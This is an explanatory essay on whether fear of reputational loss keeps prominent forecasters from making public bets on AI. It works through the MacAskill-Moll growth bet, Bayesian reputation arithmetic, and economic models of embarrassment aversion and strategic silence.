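# Do reputational stakes keep well-known people from betting on AI?

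## What is the claim about reputation and AI bets?

A public bet is a wager between named people who announce its terms so that others can see how it turns out. People have made public bets on whether AI will write a good mathematics paper, speed up economic growth, crash as an investment or end the world. But the most famous AI forecasters seem to make few public bets. One explanation is that well-known figures (people whose AI forecasts already reach a large audience that rates their judgement highly) would damage their reputation more by losing a bet than they would improve it by winning, so they have good reason not to bet.

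If reputational stakes keep well-known people from betting on AI, the people who do bet would be unrepresentative, and nobody would be checking the probabilities that famous people give in interviews.

### The parts of a bet

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three other people settled the terms of a large bet over two days on X. The bet, written up as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), is on whether US real GDP per capita will, in some quarter up to the end of 2033, be at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year before. The two sides disagree about how likely this is. MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if it happens, and Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. MacAskill's side has pledged to pay $60,000 if it loses, and Moll's side $240,000, which makes the odds 4 to 1.

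Most of the document consists of resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who has won. They name the official data series, rule out a rebound from a recession, and count only human beings in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will decide any dispute. Nobody has put money in escrow. The bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation", so a loser who failed to pay would lose their reputation, which is a second way the bet already puts it at risk.

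Odds translate into a probability by simple arithmetic. Suppose someone stakes $1,000 to win $3,000. If they win one such bet in four, they collect $3,000 once, pay out $1,000 three times, and end up where they started. The implied probability, meaning the chance of winning at which the bet breaks even in money, is 25%. In general:

implied probability = own stake ÷ (own stake + other side's stake)

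MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, so he breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Remmelt and Marcus used longer odds in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Both are users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, and this Marcus is not the AI critic Gary Marcus. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is one, so Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is 16.67%.

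An implied probability is a limit, not anyone's actual forecast. A bettor who cares only about expected money would take MacAskill's side at any probability above 20%, whether 21% or 90%. Even the limit can mislead, because a dollar is worth less to someone living through an economic explosion, as *Should you announce your bets publicly?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. A person who gives such growth a 50% chance might still sensibly bet against it at these odds, as a kind of insurance.

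People ask forecasters to bet mostly because ordinary predictions are too vague to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that forecasters who seem to be wrong can reply that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. A bet needs a date and a threshold, so it rules out those replies. It also makes exaggeration costly. The economist Alex Tabarrok is known for calling a bet a tax on bullshit, though he adds, in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), that he thinks neither side of the growth bet is guilty of any. His colleague Bryan Caplan, a longtime advocate of betting, argued at Econlib (2013) that a norm of betting would lead frivolous commentators to silence themselves, making serious ones easier to find. Gary Marcus and others had a similar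 aim when they offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet, which according to Fortune (2022) was meant to get public voices who hype AI "to stand by their claims".

### The argument in six steps

Spelled out, the reputational explanation runs like this:

1. A public loss costs a well-known figure more standing than a public win brings.
2. The money is too small to make up for this.
3. Declining a bet, or ignoring it, costs little.
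4. So well-known figures mostly decline.
5. So the bets that exist come mostly from other people.
6. So the probabilities that famous people state go untested.

Nobody seems to have published these six steps as one argument. The steps appear separately, some of them in blog comments. In a comment on Caplan's 2013 Econlib post, a reader called Daublin compared famous people to heavyweight boxers who avoid high-profile fights because, once famous, they have "little to gain and a lot to lose". The comparison covers the first step and hints at the fourth.

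The closest thing to a direct statement by a researcher concerns forecasting tournaments, in which many people put probabilities on the same questions and organisers score them. In *How to Win at Forecasting*, the psychologist Tetlock (2012) reported that younger people of lower status were much more eager to take part than their seniors. He explained, "You have a lot more to lose if you're senior and well established". It is unclear how well this applies to bets. A tournament has many questions, so luck largely cancels out and a bad score is evidence of bad judgement. The result of a single bet depends much more on luck, which gives the loser a better excuse but also means that skill offers less protection against losing.

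Economic theory has a version of this claim too. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a risky option, whose outcome everyone sees, or a safe one that reveals nothing about the expert's ability. The higher the expert's reputation, the surer they must be before they recommend the risky option, provided that failure does more damage as reputation rises and the gain from success doesn't increase enough to compensate. The result depends on this condition, and the paper includes counterexamples in which the relation reverses. The model also predicts that experts of high standing recommend the risky option less often but succeed more often when they do, which could be checked against bets.

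### What would count for or against each step

The first issue is whether losing a bet hurts a forecaster's reputation more than winning helps it. The ideal evidence would measure how highly an audience rates forecasters before and after a bet, comparing winners with losers and famous people with obscure ones. The existing evidence is mostly anecdote and argument. Caplan once wrote that people who don't bet are knaves, and readers of that post at Econlib (2016) disagreed about this issue. One, Greg G, held that the real penalty for losing is the likely public humiliation, since people usually forget bad predictions and a public bet makes sure that they don't. The biologist Paul Ehrlich fits that description, as commenters were still citing his loss to the economist Julian Simon decades later. Another reader, John S, thought that Caplan risked nothing, because he would get credit for winning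 and could still claim credit for bravery if he lost.

Tetlock thinks that if the election forecaster Nate Silver had given Barack Obama an 80% chance of winning in 2012 and Obama had lost, Silver's credibility "would have cratered", even though 20% events are not unusual. This only partly supports the claim about reputation, because Tetlock says the public also overreacts to hits, treating a forecaster as a fool or a god. Overreaction in both directions doesn't by itself make a miss hurt more than a hit helps. The forecaster's reputation must also be so high already that another hit adds little.

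The reputational stakes also depend on the opponent. In a post at Econlib (2010), Caplan said that even his small bets put reputation and bragging rights at stake, so he prefers to bet against famous people. He wrote that Simon's victory would have impressed fewer people if Simon had beaten a random Malthusian. A famous person seems to have less reason to accept a bet from an unknown challenger (the person who publicly offers the bet), because winning it would prove very little. A well-known figure who refuses unknown challengers but accepts equally well-known ones would fit the reputational account.

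If a well-known figure turns down a bet and then accepts it at a larger stake or better odds, the first offer had too little money in it to make up for the possible loss of standing. If no sum persuades them, either the loss of standing is enormous or something else is stopping them. Caplan's experience suggests something else. He kept his stakes low because he wanted people to accept, and he thought spouses would react much worse to a $25,000 bet than to a $100 one. People who back away as the stakes rise are showing ordinary caution about money, which has little to do with fame. The sums are not always small, since Ho stands to lose $200,000 on the growth bet. The size of the stake probably doesn't matter to Musk, as Marcus's side conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" to him.

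The argument also requires that refusing a bet do little harm to a forecaster's reputation. It would fail if audiences thought the way advocates of betting do. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* on Overcoming Bias, argues that people who seem to evade incentives for accuracy deserve more suspicion, and Caplan's word "knaves" is plainly a condemnation. But Hanson concedes in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, also on Overcoming Bias, that in most social worlds, offering to bet on a claim earns it little extra respect. Listeners who give little credit for such an offer are unlikely to penalize someone for refusing one. The audience for AI forecasts may be an exception, since it includes many people who take betting seriously. A drop in a forecaster's standing after a public refusal would be good evidence that it is.

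Refusals by well-known people are limited evidence that reputation deters them, because most other people may refuse too. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reported messaging prominent people who worry about AI to propose bets, with "no success so far". That fits the argument, but Caplan guessed in 2010 that small sums were enough to deter more than 95% of everyone who disagreed with him. A better test would compare how often famous and obscure people accept similar offers.

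Counting who made the existing bets can also mislead. Well-known figures are a tiny share of the people with opinions about AI, so most bets would come from others even if fame made no difference. The reputational account holds only if well-known people are rarer among bettors than among people who make comparable forecasts in public. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who bet differ from those who do not. A commenter in the forum thread *Resorting constantly to bets can be bad for optics* complains that betting causes a strong selection effect and so does more harm than good to the search for truth. MacAskill and Moll are counterexamples, since both were well known in their fields before they bet.

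The last step fails if some other method tests the same forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent predictions about AI without requiring anyone to bet. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and found that one had come true. Geoffrey Hinton and Musk were among those whose forecasts were wrong. This method can test a flat claim that something will happen by 2025, but a stated probability of 20% is consistent with either outcome, so testing a person's probabilities requires a longer record of their forecasts and how they turned out.

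### Rival explanations

Reputation is one of several reasons why a person might not bet on AI, and the others need no asymmetry between winning and losing.

- **Unclear terms.** The writer Freddie deBoer, whom Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, offered a bet on unemployment, wages and GDP because he thought terms like AGI (artificial general intelligence) too fuzzy to settle one.
- **Long waits.** The losers of the growth bet may not have to pay until early 2034.
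- **Money being useless after a catastrophe.** Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect on being right, which is why Caplan (2017) paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front, in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there in 2030.
- **Legal limits.** Gambling laws differ from place to place, and a winner may have no way to make a stranger in another country pay.
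- **Dislike of gambling.** Hanson lists several ways in which an offer to bet looks bad, among them that it can seem confrontational, imprudent or greedy.

Confident people may also never have thought their claims were as probable as their listeners assumed. In *Why the Confident Don't Bet* (Bet On It), Caplan borrows Hanson's suggestion that "confident" often describes a bid for status. A person who is confident only in that sense has no reason to expect to win a bet.

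Most of these explanations apply as much to an unknown graduate student as to a celebrity, so if famous people refused bets more often, that would favour the reputational explanation. It wouldn't be conclusive, because betting also becomes more of a nuisance with fame. In a December 2024 Econlib post on why he doesn't bet, the economist Scott Sumner imagined challenging Musk and winning, and called the prospect a nightmare. He thought hostile readers of his blog would have bombarded him with demands for more bets and taunted him whenever he refused. The nuisance comes from winning, but it grows with the size of the audience, just as the reputational risk is supposed to.

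## Why would losing cost a well-known person more than winning brings?

An audience that expects a forecaster to win learns much more from a loss than from a win. So even a fair audience will usually lower its opinion of a well-known person after a lost bet by more than it would raise it after a win. This alone doesn't give anyone a reason to avoid betting. Several further assumptions would supply a reason, but some of them imply that obscure people have more reason to avoid betting than famous people do.

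### One bet, worked through

Reputation here means the audience's probability that a person is a skilled forecaster. We assume that everyone is either skilled or unskilled, and we use made-up win rates for a certain kind of bet, 70% for skilled forecasters and 40% for unskilled ones.

If 100 forecasters each have a reputation of 0.9 and the audience is right about them, 90 are skilled and 10 are not. Each makes one bet, and 63 of the skilled forecasters and 4 of the unskilled ones win. By Bayes' rule, a winner's reputation should now be the skilled share of the 67 winners, which is 63/67, or 0.94. The 33 losers include 27 skilled forecasters, so a loser's reputation should be 27/33, or 0.82. A loss therefore lowers a forecaster's reputation by 0.08, while a win raises it by only 0.04.

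The same calculation for people with lower reputations gives:

| Reputation before | Audience's probability of a win | After a win | After a loss | Rise | Fall | Fall ÷ rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The last column is simply the audience's odds that the person wins. At a reputation of 0.9 those odds are 67 to 33, or about 2 to 1, and a loss moves the reputation about twice as far as a win. To see why, let r be the reputation, w the audience's probability of a win, and d the gap between a skilled and an unskilled forecaster's chance of winning, which is 0.3 here. Then:

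rise after a win = r × (1 − r) × d ÷ w

fall after a loss = r × (1 − r) × d ÷ (1 − w)

The fall divided by the rise is w ÷ (1 − w), the odds of a win. The economist Rick Harbaugh derives both formulas in *Embarrassment Aversion* (2023), a draft paper on why people avoid gambles that could make them look unskilled.

Fame affects the ratio only through w. Suppose the person with a reputation of 0.9 takes a side that skilled forecasters win 40% of the time and unskilled ones 10%. The audience now expects a loss (w = 0.37), and a win would add 0.07 to the person's reputation while a loss would take away 0.04. The comparison with heavyweight boxers therefore fits only favourites. Audiences often, but not always, see famous forecasters as favourites.

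The table also poses a problem for the reputational explanation, because the person at 0.5 loses twice as many points of reputation after a lost bet as the person at 0.9. Audiences have usually seen a lot of a well-known figure, or think they have, so one result doesn't change their opinion much, and it changes even less if the bet is mostly luck. If skilled forecasters win 55% of the time and unskilled ones 45%, the person at 0.9 rises to 0.92 or falls to 0.88, and the fall is only about 1.2 times the rise.

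### Why the larger fall deters nobody by itself

After their bets, 67 of the 100 forecasters have a reputation of 0.94 and 33 have a reputation of 0.82. The average is still 0.9, because the bets did not change how many of them are skilled. The falls are twice as large as the rises but happen half as often, so the expected change is zero. It is also zero for any other starting reputation and any pair of percentages.

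Under Bayes' rule, the average of a rational audience's possible later beliefs must always equal the belief the audience started with. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an influential paper on how one person can persuade another by choosing what evidence to produce, shows that this is the only limit on what evidence can do to the audience's beliefs.

A well-known figure who cares equally about every point of reputation, and knows no more than the audience about their own skill or the bet, expects no change in reputation on average. If the odds are even slightly in their favour, they should take the bet for the money. A loss would hurt their reputation more than a win would help it, as the first step of the reputational argument claims, but that alone gives them no reason to decline. A reason to decline requires a further assumption about how people value reputation, what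 they know, or how audiences behave.

### A dislike of risk to reputation

People dislike gambling with their reputation, much as they dislike gambling with their savings. Cowen and Glazer (2003), in *Esteem and Risk Aversion*, assume that losing some esteem hurts more than gaining the same amount pleases. They ask the reader to imagine an open debate about whether he or she is a good person. They think almost anyone would come away hurt, even if the favourable opinions outnumbered the insults. They offer self-deception as one explanation. People tend to assume that those who say nothing about them think well of them, so praise adds little to what they already believed, while an insult is hard to explain away.

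Harbaugh measures this dislike with the embarrassment premium, the extra expected money a person needs before they will risk their reputation for skill on a gamble. In the model, a person's wellbeing is their money plus the value they put on their reputation. In the numerical examples, that value is −1 divided by reputation, a curve that economists often use for attitudes to wealth. The curve is very steep when reputation is low and nearly flat when it is high, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth 5 units of money, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth about 0.14.

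For the 70% and 40% bet, this curve gives a premium of about 0.005 for the person with a reputation of 0.9 and 0.21 for the person at 0.5. If a unit of money is $1,000, the well-known person needs about $5 to accept the risk, the person at 0.5 needs about $214, and the person at 0.1 needs nearly $3,500. In this form, a dislike of risk to reputation deters lesser-known people much more than well-known ones.

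The choice of curve matters, but a gentler one would still deter the well-known person less. If the curve bends equally at every level of reputation, the premium is proportional to the variance of the reputation after the bet, which is about seven times larger at 0.5 than at 0.9. To deter the well-known person more, the curve would have to bend at least about seven times as sharply near 0.9 as near 0.5. There is no obvious reason it would, unless something particular happens to people who drop a little from the top.

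The argument could also hold if a point of reputation is worth more to a well-known person, because it reflects the opinion of a million people rather than a few thousand, and because book sales and speaking fees depend on it. With Harbaugh's curve, a point would need to be worth 45 times as much for the two premiums to be equal. A famous AI researcher's audience could easily be more than 45 times the size of a graduate student's. It is much less clear that the value of a reputation grows in proportion to the audience, since people presumably care most about the opinion of their colleagues and friends, whose number is limited.

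Experiments could in principle show how the curve bends. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, put money values on both feelings by making people's exercise and charitable behaviour public. High performers gained significantly from pride, and low performers lost significantly from shame. A similar experiment on forecasters would need to compare people of different standing and separate the pain of losing reputation from the pain of having little to begin with.

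### A line that an authority must stay above

Many of the decisions that make a person well known are yes-or-no. An editor either asks someone for a comment or calls somebody else, and a conference has a fixed number of keynote slots. Suppose people count a forecaster as an authority only if their reputation is above 0.85, and the forecaster cares only about being an authority.

The person with a reputation of 0.9 remains an authority after a win, which takes them to 0.94, but not after a loss, which takes them to 0.82. Betting therefore gives them a 33% chance of losing that status and no chance of gaining anything. The person at 0.5 ends up below the threshold either way, so they have no reputational reason to care about the result. A threshold, unlike a general dislike of risk, therefore deters the well-known person but not the lesser-known one.

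The deterrent can be strong. Suppose the well-known person bets at even money, and both they and their audience put their chance of winning at 67%. Their expected profit is 34% of the stake, and their expected reputational loss is 33% of what being an authority is worth to them. To break even, they would have to stake nearly that full value. If it is $500,000, a $10,000 bet is far too small.

But the threshold should make only a narrow group reluctant to bet. With these numbers, one loss pushes a person below the line only if they start between 0.85 and about 0.92. Someone at 0.95 would fall to about 0.90 and remain an authority, so the account predicts that very famous people will be indifferent. It also predicts that people between about 0.76 and 0.85 will be keen to bet, since a win would carry them over the line and they don't yet have the status of an authority to lose.

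Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has the same structure. A judge will convict a defendant only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the initial probability of guilt is 30%. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. The prosecutor can do much better by designing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and still convicts 60% of the time, because an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%. Evidence can only help this prosecutor, since the judge was going to acquit anyway. If the initial probability had been 60%, the judge would have convicted without any evidence, and the prosecutor would have had no reason to investigate. A well-known figure above the line is in much the same position.

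Winning one ordinary bet won't lift someone from far below the line to above it. To get from 0.5 to above 0.85 with a single win, a person needs a bet that skilled forecasters win nearly six times as often as unskilled ones. Very few bets are like that, and most of them will be long shots, because unskilled forecasters must have little chance of winning. If obscure people think about their standing this way, they should be drawn to bold predictions that hardly anyone else would make.

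Different editors presumably have different standards. If those standards are spread evenly, the steps blur into a smooth slope and the effect disappears. It survives if many of them cluster a little below the well-known person's current reputation. The line could also exist only in the person's own head. In chess, a player's personal best seems to work as a reference point. *Personal bests and gender* (2024) followed this up in 22 million games by more than 250,000 players, and found that men and women behave very differently around their personal bests, both in how well they play and in whether they compete. People near such a line may therefore not all react in the same way.

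### Knowing better than the audience

People often have some idea of how good they are, or at least how good their case is on the question at hand, which the calculation so far has left out. The audience gives someone with a reputation of 0.9 a 67% chance of winning. If that person privately puts the chance at only 50%, they expect their reputation to fall by 0.02, to 0.88. The audience gives someone with a reputation of 0.5 a 55% chance. If that person knows they are skilled, their chance is 70%, and they expect their reputation to rise by 0.05.

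In general, the expected change in reputation is the person's own probability of winning minus the audience's, multiplied by the difference between their reputation after a win and after a loss. People should therefore avoid bets when the audience overrates them and look for bets when it underrates them. Cowen and Glazer notice this about games of skill, where the people who bet, such as pool hustlers, often know something that others don't about who is good.

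Private knowledge of their own skill would deter well-known people as a group only if the audience overrates them as a group. If the audience is right on average, 90% of the people with a reputation of 0.9 are skilled. Each of them can expect to gain from betting, but only by about 0.004, because the audience already thinks they are very likely skilled. The unskilled 10% can expect to lose 0.03 each. Most well-known people would then have a very small reason to bet, and a few would have a larger reason not to.

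Losing may well harm a well-known person's reputation more than winning helps it. They can know that their chance of winning a particular bet on particular terms is lower than their followers think, without doubting their general ability. They may have expressed more confidence than they had, as Caplan suspects confident people in general do. They may also wonder why the challenger is so keen to bet. A challenger who chose the question, the date and the threshold probably chose ones that favour the challenger, and followers who see only a celebrity and a stranger won't take this into account.

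Forecasters' private knowledge of their own ability can distort what they do even if they are not averse to risk. In *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov 2026), forecasters know how able they are, and the market pays each one a wage equal to the probability that he or she is highly able, given the record and the outcome. The more able forecasters change their forecast when new evidence contradicts it, but the less able ones may keep their first forecast because changing it could cast doubt on their competence. The wage rises linearly with reputation, so this stubbornness comes from private knowledge rather than fear of risk. The paper studies forecast revisions rather than bets.

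### Losses that more people hear about

These calculations assume that the audience hears about wins and losses equally often. If losses make better stories, the average is no longer zero. Suppose everyone hears about a loss but only half the audience hears about a win. The person at 0.9 then loses about 0.014 on average by betting, and the person at 0.5 loses about 0.038.

If the gap in attention between a loss and a win is the same for both people, the lesser-known one again suffers more. Losing publicly is a special problem for famous people only if that gap grows with fame. This seems plausible when a celebrity loses to an unknown person, since the story is then about the celebrity. But when two well-known people bet against each other, the same story covers both the loss and the win. For example, people who remember that Ehrlich lost his bet also remember that Simon won it.

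The audience must also fail to notice that its information is lopsided. If people knew they heard about every loss but only half the wins, they would treat silence about a completed bet as mildly good news, and the average would return to zero. Few people are likely to be that careful, especially if they have forgotten the bet.

The psychology of first impressions gives only weak support to the idea that a lost bet affects a reputation more than a won one. Much psychological research finds that bad information attracts more attention than good information and counts for more, but judgements of competence may be an exception. According to an influential theory, a cold or immoral act reveals more about a person's character than a kind one does, because nasty people are sometimes nice. Good performances, however, should count for more than bad ones in judgements of competence, because able people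 have off days and people without ability rarely do brilliant work. On this theory, a correct forecast that nobody else made would raise a reputation more than a failed one would lower it. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* reports little evidence of these asymmetries in either direction. This research doesn't rule out that more people hear about a loss than a win.

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, argue that every bet brings credit or blame as well as money, and that people who know the subject can expect more credit and less blame. Football experts can credit their expertise when they predict a result correctly and call it an upset when they are wrong, whereas people who know nothing about football look lucky when they are right and ignorant when they are wrong. If audiences judge AI forecasts this way, betting should be more attractive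 to a well-known expert than to an amateur.

In one of their experiments, 55 students answered general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were. They could then bet either on their answer or on a lottery with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. Students mostly chose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65% and mostly bet on their answer when it was higher. They did this even though they were overconfident. Those who played for cash estimated, on average, a 60% chance of being right, but 47% of their answers were correct.

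This is evidence that people like to bet on subjects they think they understand. It is weaker evidence about reputation because the students were choosing bets and nobody measured what observers thought of experts who lost. Heath and Tversky also make an exception for situations where experts are supposed to know all the facts, and where failure probably embarrasses them more than it does novices. Forecasts about AI mostly call for an educated guess, so the excuse should be available, though it is harder to use for someone who has told interviewers that the outcome is certain.

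### The confident side has more to lose

Harbaugh's most useful result for bets on AI is about which side a person takes. In the model, a person is either skilled or unskilled and, in the simplest version, doesn't know which. An observer knows the odds of the gamble and sees how it turns out. The person likes to look skilled and dislikes uncertainty about how skilled they will look. They especially dislike the possibility of looking inept, which economists call downside risk aversion.

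From these assumptions Harbaugh proves that the embarrassment premium is always positive, and that it is lower for a long shot than for a matching near-certainty. Two gambles match if the chance of winning one equals the chance of losing the other and skill makes the same difference to both. In the main example, the person's reputation starts at 0.5. Skilled people win the long shot 36% of the time and unskilled people 4%, while skilled people win the near-certainty 96% of the time and unskilled people 64%. The middle row below shows an even gamble, taken from a talk Harbaugh gave about the paper, that skilled people win 75% of the time and unskilled people 25%.

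| Gamble | Chance of winning | Reputation after a win | Reputation after a loss | Embarrassment premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 20% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2/9 |
| Even | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| Near-certainty | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4/3 |

Losing the long shot is common but damages a person's reputation only a little, because most skilled people lose it too. Losing the near-certainty is rare, but it lowers the person's reputation from 0.5 to 0.1, because hardly any skilled people fail at something so easy. Neither gamble is obviously worse. In both, the average reputation afterwards is 0.5, and the gap between winning and losing is the same. But only the near-certainty can leave the person looking inept, and someone who especially dislikes that needs six times as much money to accept it.

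The odds of the growth bet happen to match this example, with MacAskill on the 20% side and Moll on the 80% side. If an audience took those odds at face value, a loss would embarrass Moll much more than MacAskill, because MacAskill could explain his loss by saying that a 20% chance had been worth betting on.

For well-known people, the size of the difference depends on why they care about reputation. Suppose again that someone's reputation is 0.9, and that they can bet on a 20% long shot or an 80% near-certainty, where skill raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points in each. Losing the long shot lowers their reputation to 0.88, and losing the near-certainty lowers it to 0.81. On Harbaugh's curve the two premiums are almost equal, because neither loss brings the person close to looking inept. But if the person must stay above 0.85 to count as an authority, only the near-certainty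 puts that position at risk, with a 20% chance of losing it.

So a well-known person who worries about reputation should prefer the side that is expected to lose. This makes it harder to use bets to check confident claims, because the bets that would test the boldest claims also risk the most embarrassment. Someone who has publicly called an event 95% likely can back that claim only by betting that it will happen, and an opponent who thinks it less likely will want long odds.

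The result depends on the audience knowing the odds. Harbaugh shows that the preference reverses if observers are unsure enough whether a gamble was a long shot or a near-certainty. Observers then judge all losers about equally harshly, and the long shot is worse because it loses more often. Even if the full terms of a bet are public, most people who hear that someone lost it may never see them. A well-known person who sensibly takes a bet with a 20% chance of winning could end up in a headline that mentions only the loss.

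Harbaugh distinguishes performance skill, the ability to do the thing itself, from evaluation skill, the ability to judge the odds. A bet on AI also tests evaluation skill. In the cases Harbaugh treats as standard, long shots have the same advantage when evaluation skill is being judged, provided nobody sees how a refused bet would have turned out. If people can see that, refusing becomes risky too.

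### Why small stakes don't help

In standard economic theory, people are cautious about bets because extra money is worth less to them the more they have. This doesn't explain caution about small sums. Harbaugh's talk cites a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If the falling value of extra money were the only reason, the same person should also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $718,190. Hardly anyone would do that, so people who refuse small favourable bets must dislike something other than the loss of money.

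Embarrassment is a possible explanation because it doesn't shrink with the stake. Cowen and Glazer point out that someone can lose a single dollar on a football game and a lot of esteem, since they miscalculated whatever the size of the bet. In Harbaugh's model, the premium remains even when two friends bet for no money. Expected profit does shrink with the stake. The person at 0.5 needs $214 to risk their reputation on the 70% and 40% bet. At even money, with a 55% chance of winning, the expected profit is 10% of the stake, so they need a stake of more than $2,100. A $100 bet offers them an expected $10 for the same risk.

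Offering larger stakes might therefore be a better way to get well-known people to bet, although Caplan kept his stakes small so that people would accept. Both approaches can make sense, because a larger stake increases the financial risk but also offers more money to make up for the risk to reputation. Which effect matters more probably depends on the person's wealth. A billionaire would hardly worry about losing a larger stake, but the winnings would have to be very large to make up for the reputational risk.

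The model assumes that the audience stays the same whatever the stake, but a $240,000 bet attracts more attention than a $100 one. If more people hear about a loss when the stake is larger, the embarrassment grows too, and a larger prize may never outweigh it.

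## Why does declining a bet cost so little?

Declining a bet does little damage to a forecaster's reputation, mainly because almost everyone declines and an audience can't tell their reasons apart. In theory, declining could do a lot of damage, even more than losing. The damage depends on whether the audience expected the person to accept, and on whether anyone remembers the refusal once the outcome is known.

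### Why silence should look like doubt

In an argument economists call unraveling, people with good news reveal it, and this exposes everybody else. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the business-school professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, explains the argument using firms. The firm with the best news announces it. Investors then assume that a silent firm doesn't have the best news, so the firm with the second-best news speaks up, and so on.

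The same thing could happen with bets. Suppose five forecasters all say publicly that AI will pass some test by 2030, but privately put the chance at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Someone offers each of them a bet, and accepting shows the audience how confident they are. If all five stay silent, the audience can only assume the average, 70%. The forecaster at 90% therefore looks better by accepting. The other four average 65%, so the one at 80% accepts too, which lowers the average of the rest to 60%. The forecasters at 70% and 60% accept for the same reason. Only the one at 50% stays silent, and the audience can infer that this forecaster is the least confident.

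### Why silence usually reveals little

Unraveling often fails in practice. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) lists the usual explanations. Revealing good news may take money or effort, the audience may not know whether a silent person has any news to reveal, or the audience may not think through what the silence implies. All three apply to bets. Settling the terms takes time, a famous person may never have seen the offer, and few followers will ask what a confident person would have done.

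Suppose the 100 forecasters from the earlier example, each with a reputation of 0.9, can now decline the bet. Skilled forecasters who take it win 70% of the time, and unskilled ones win 40% of the time.

| Who accepts | Reputation after declining | After accepting and losing | After accepting and winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the skilled, 20% of the unskilled | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 20% of the skilled, 10% of the unskilled | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
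| 80% of the skilled, 40% of the unskilled | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the top row, skilled and unskilled people are equally likely to accept. Declining doesn't affect a person's reputation, and losing lowers it by 0.08, as the reputational argument requires. In the other two rows, skilled people are twice as likely to accept, so accepting is evidence of skill. They are also half as likely to lose, so losing is equally strong evidence against skill, and the two cancel exactly.

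In the middle row, declining lowers reputation by only 0.01, because most skilled people decline too, but accepting is better for reputation than declining, whether the person wins or loses. A well-known person who cared only about reputation would therefore take the bet. The reputational argument thus requires both a small penalty for declining and an audience that gives little credit for accepting. If 20% of skilled people accept, losing is worse than declining only if skilled people are less than 1.8 times as likely to accept as unskilled ones.

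Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for AI forecasters. Hanson remarks that offers to bet earn little extra respect, which suggests that most audiences behave as if the ratio were close to 1.

Experimental evidence on how people judge silence is mixed. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Followers of a famous forecaster get very little such feedback.

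But people can also judge silence harshly. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants chose between dating partners after seeing their answers to questions about bad behaviour, such as making false insurance claims. Participants were much more likely to choose someone who answered everything, even if the answer was "Frequently", than someone who had chosen not to answer. They saw the refusal next to the question. Refusing a direct public challenge is somewhat similar, so it probably hurts a person's reputation more than never having bet. Ignoring the challenge, as Musk did with Gary Marcus's, may do less damage than an explicit no, because fewer people notice.

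### Why well-known people can afford to stay silent

The people with the best news are sometimes the least inclined to announce it. Harbaugh and To looked at the voicemail greetings of economics faculty in one US state, all of whom had PhDs. At universities without doctoral programs, 33 of 121 used a title such as "Dr." or "Professor", compared with 6 of 128 at the more prestigious universities with doctoral programs.

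Harbaugh and To's explanation is that the audience already knows something about the person. In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and anyone above 0.4 can prove that they are. The audience has also heard rumours, which are more favourable about better people. Someone of quality 0.4 who stays silent can expect a rating of about 0.47. If the audience assumes that anyone who shows proof has only just qualified, showing it brings a rating of 0.4. Everyone who could show proof therefore does better by staying silent, and the best people gain the most because the rumours about them are the most favourable.

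A famous forecaster who takes on a stranger could look similarly anxious to prove something. Even Caplan found this kind of reasoning persuasive. After hearing Harbaugh present the paper, he wrote at Econlib (2006) that inappropriate bragging often lowers a person's standing even when it is true. The comparison with bets is loose because a job title, unlike a forecast, can't turn out to be wrong. The model also has an exception when a standard is so hard to meet that even the best people gain by showing they meet it. A well-known forecaster might therefore ignore easy bets and still want to win a difficult one.

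Evidence that will arrive anyway can have the same effect. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) models banks that can pay to prove their soundness before a regulator publishes stress tests. The soundest banks stay silent because they expect to do well in the tests. Silence then looks less bad, so slightly weaker banks stay silent too, which makes silence look better still. A small improvement in the tests can set off this reverse unraveling.

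A forecaster who expects events to prove them right may feel the same way about a bet. But investors in the model wait for the stress test before they act, whereas editors and conference organisers can't wait until 2033 to find out who was right about economic growth. They have to rely on other evidence, such as prizes, past work and earlier forecasts, and well-known people usually have more of it.

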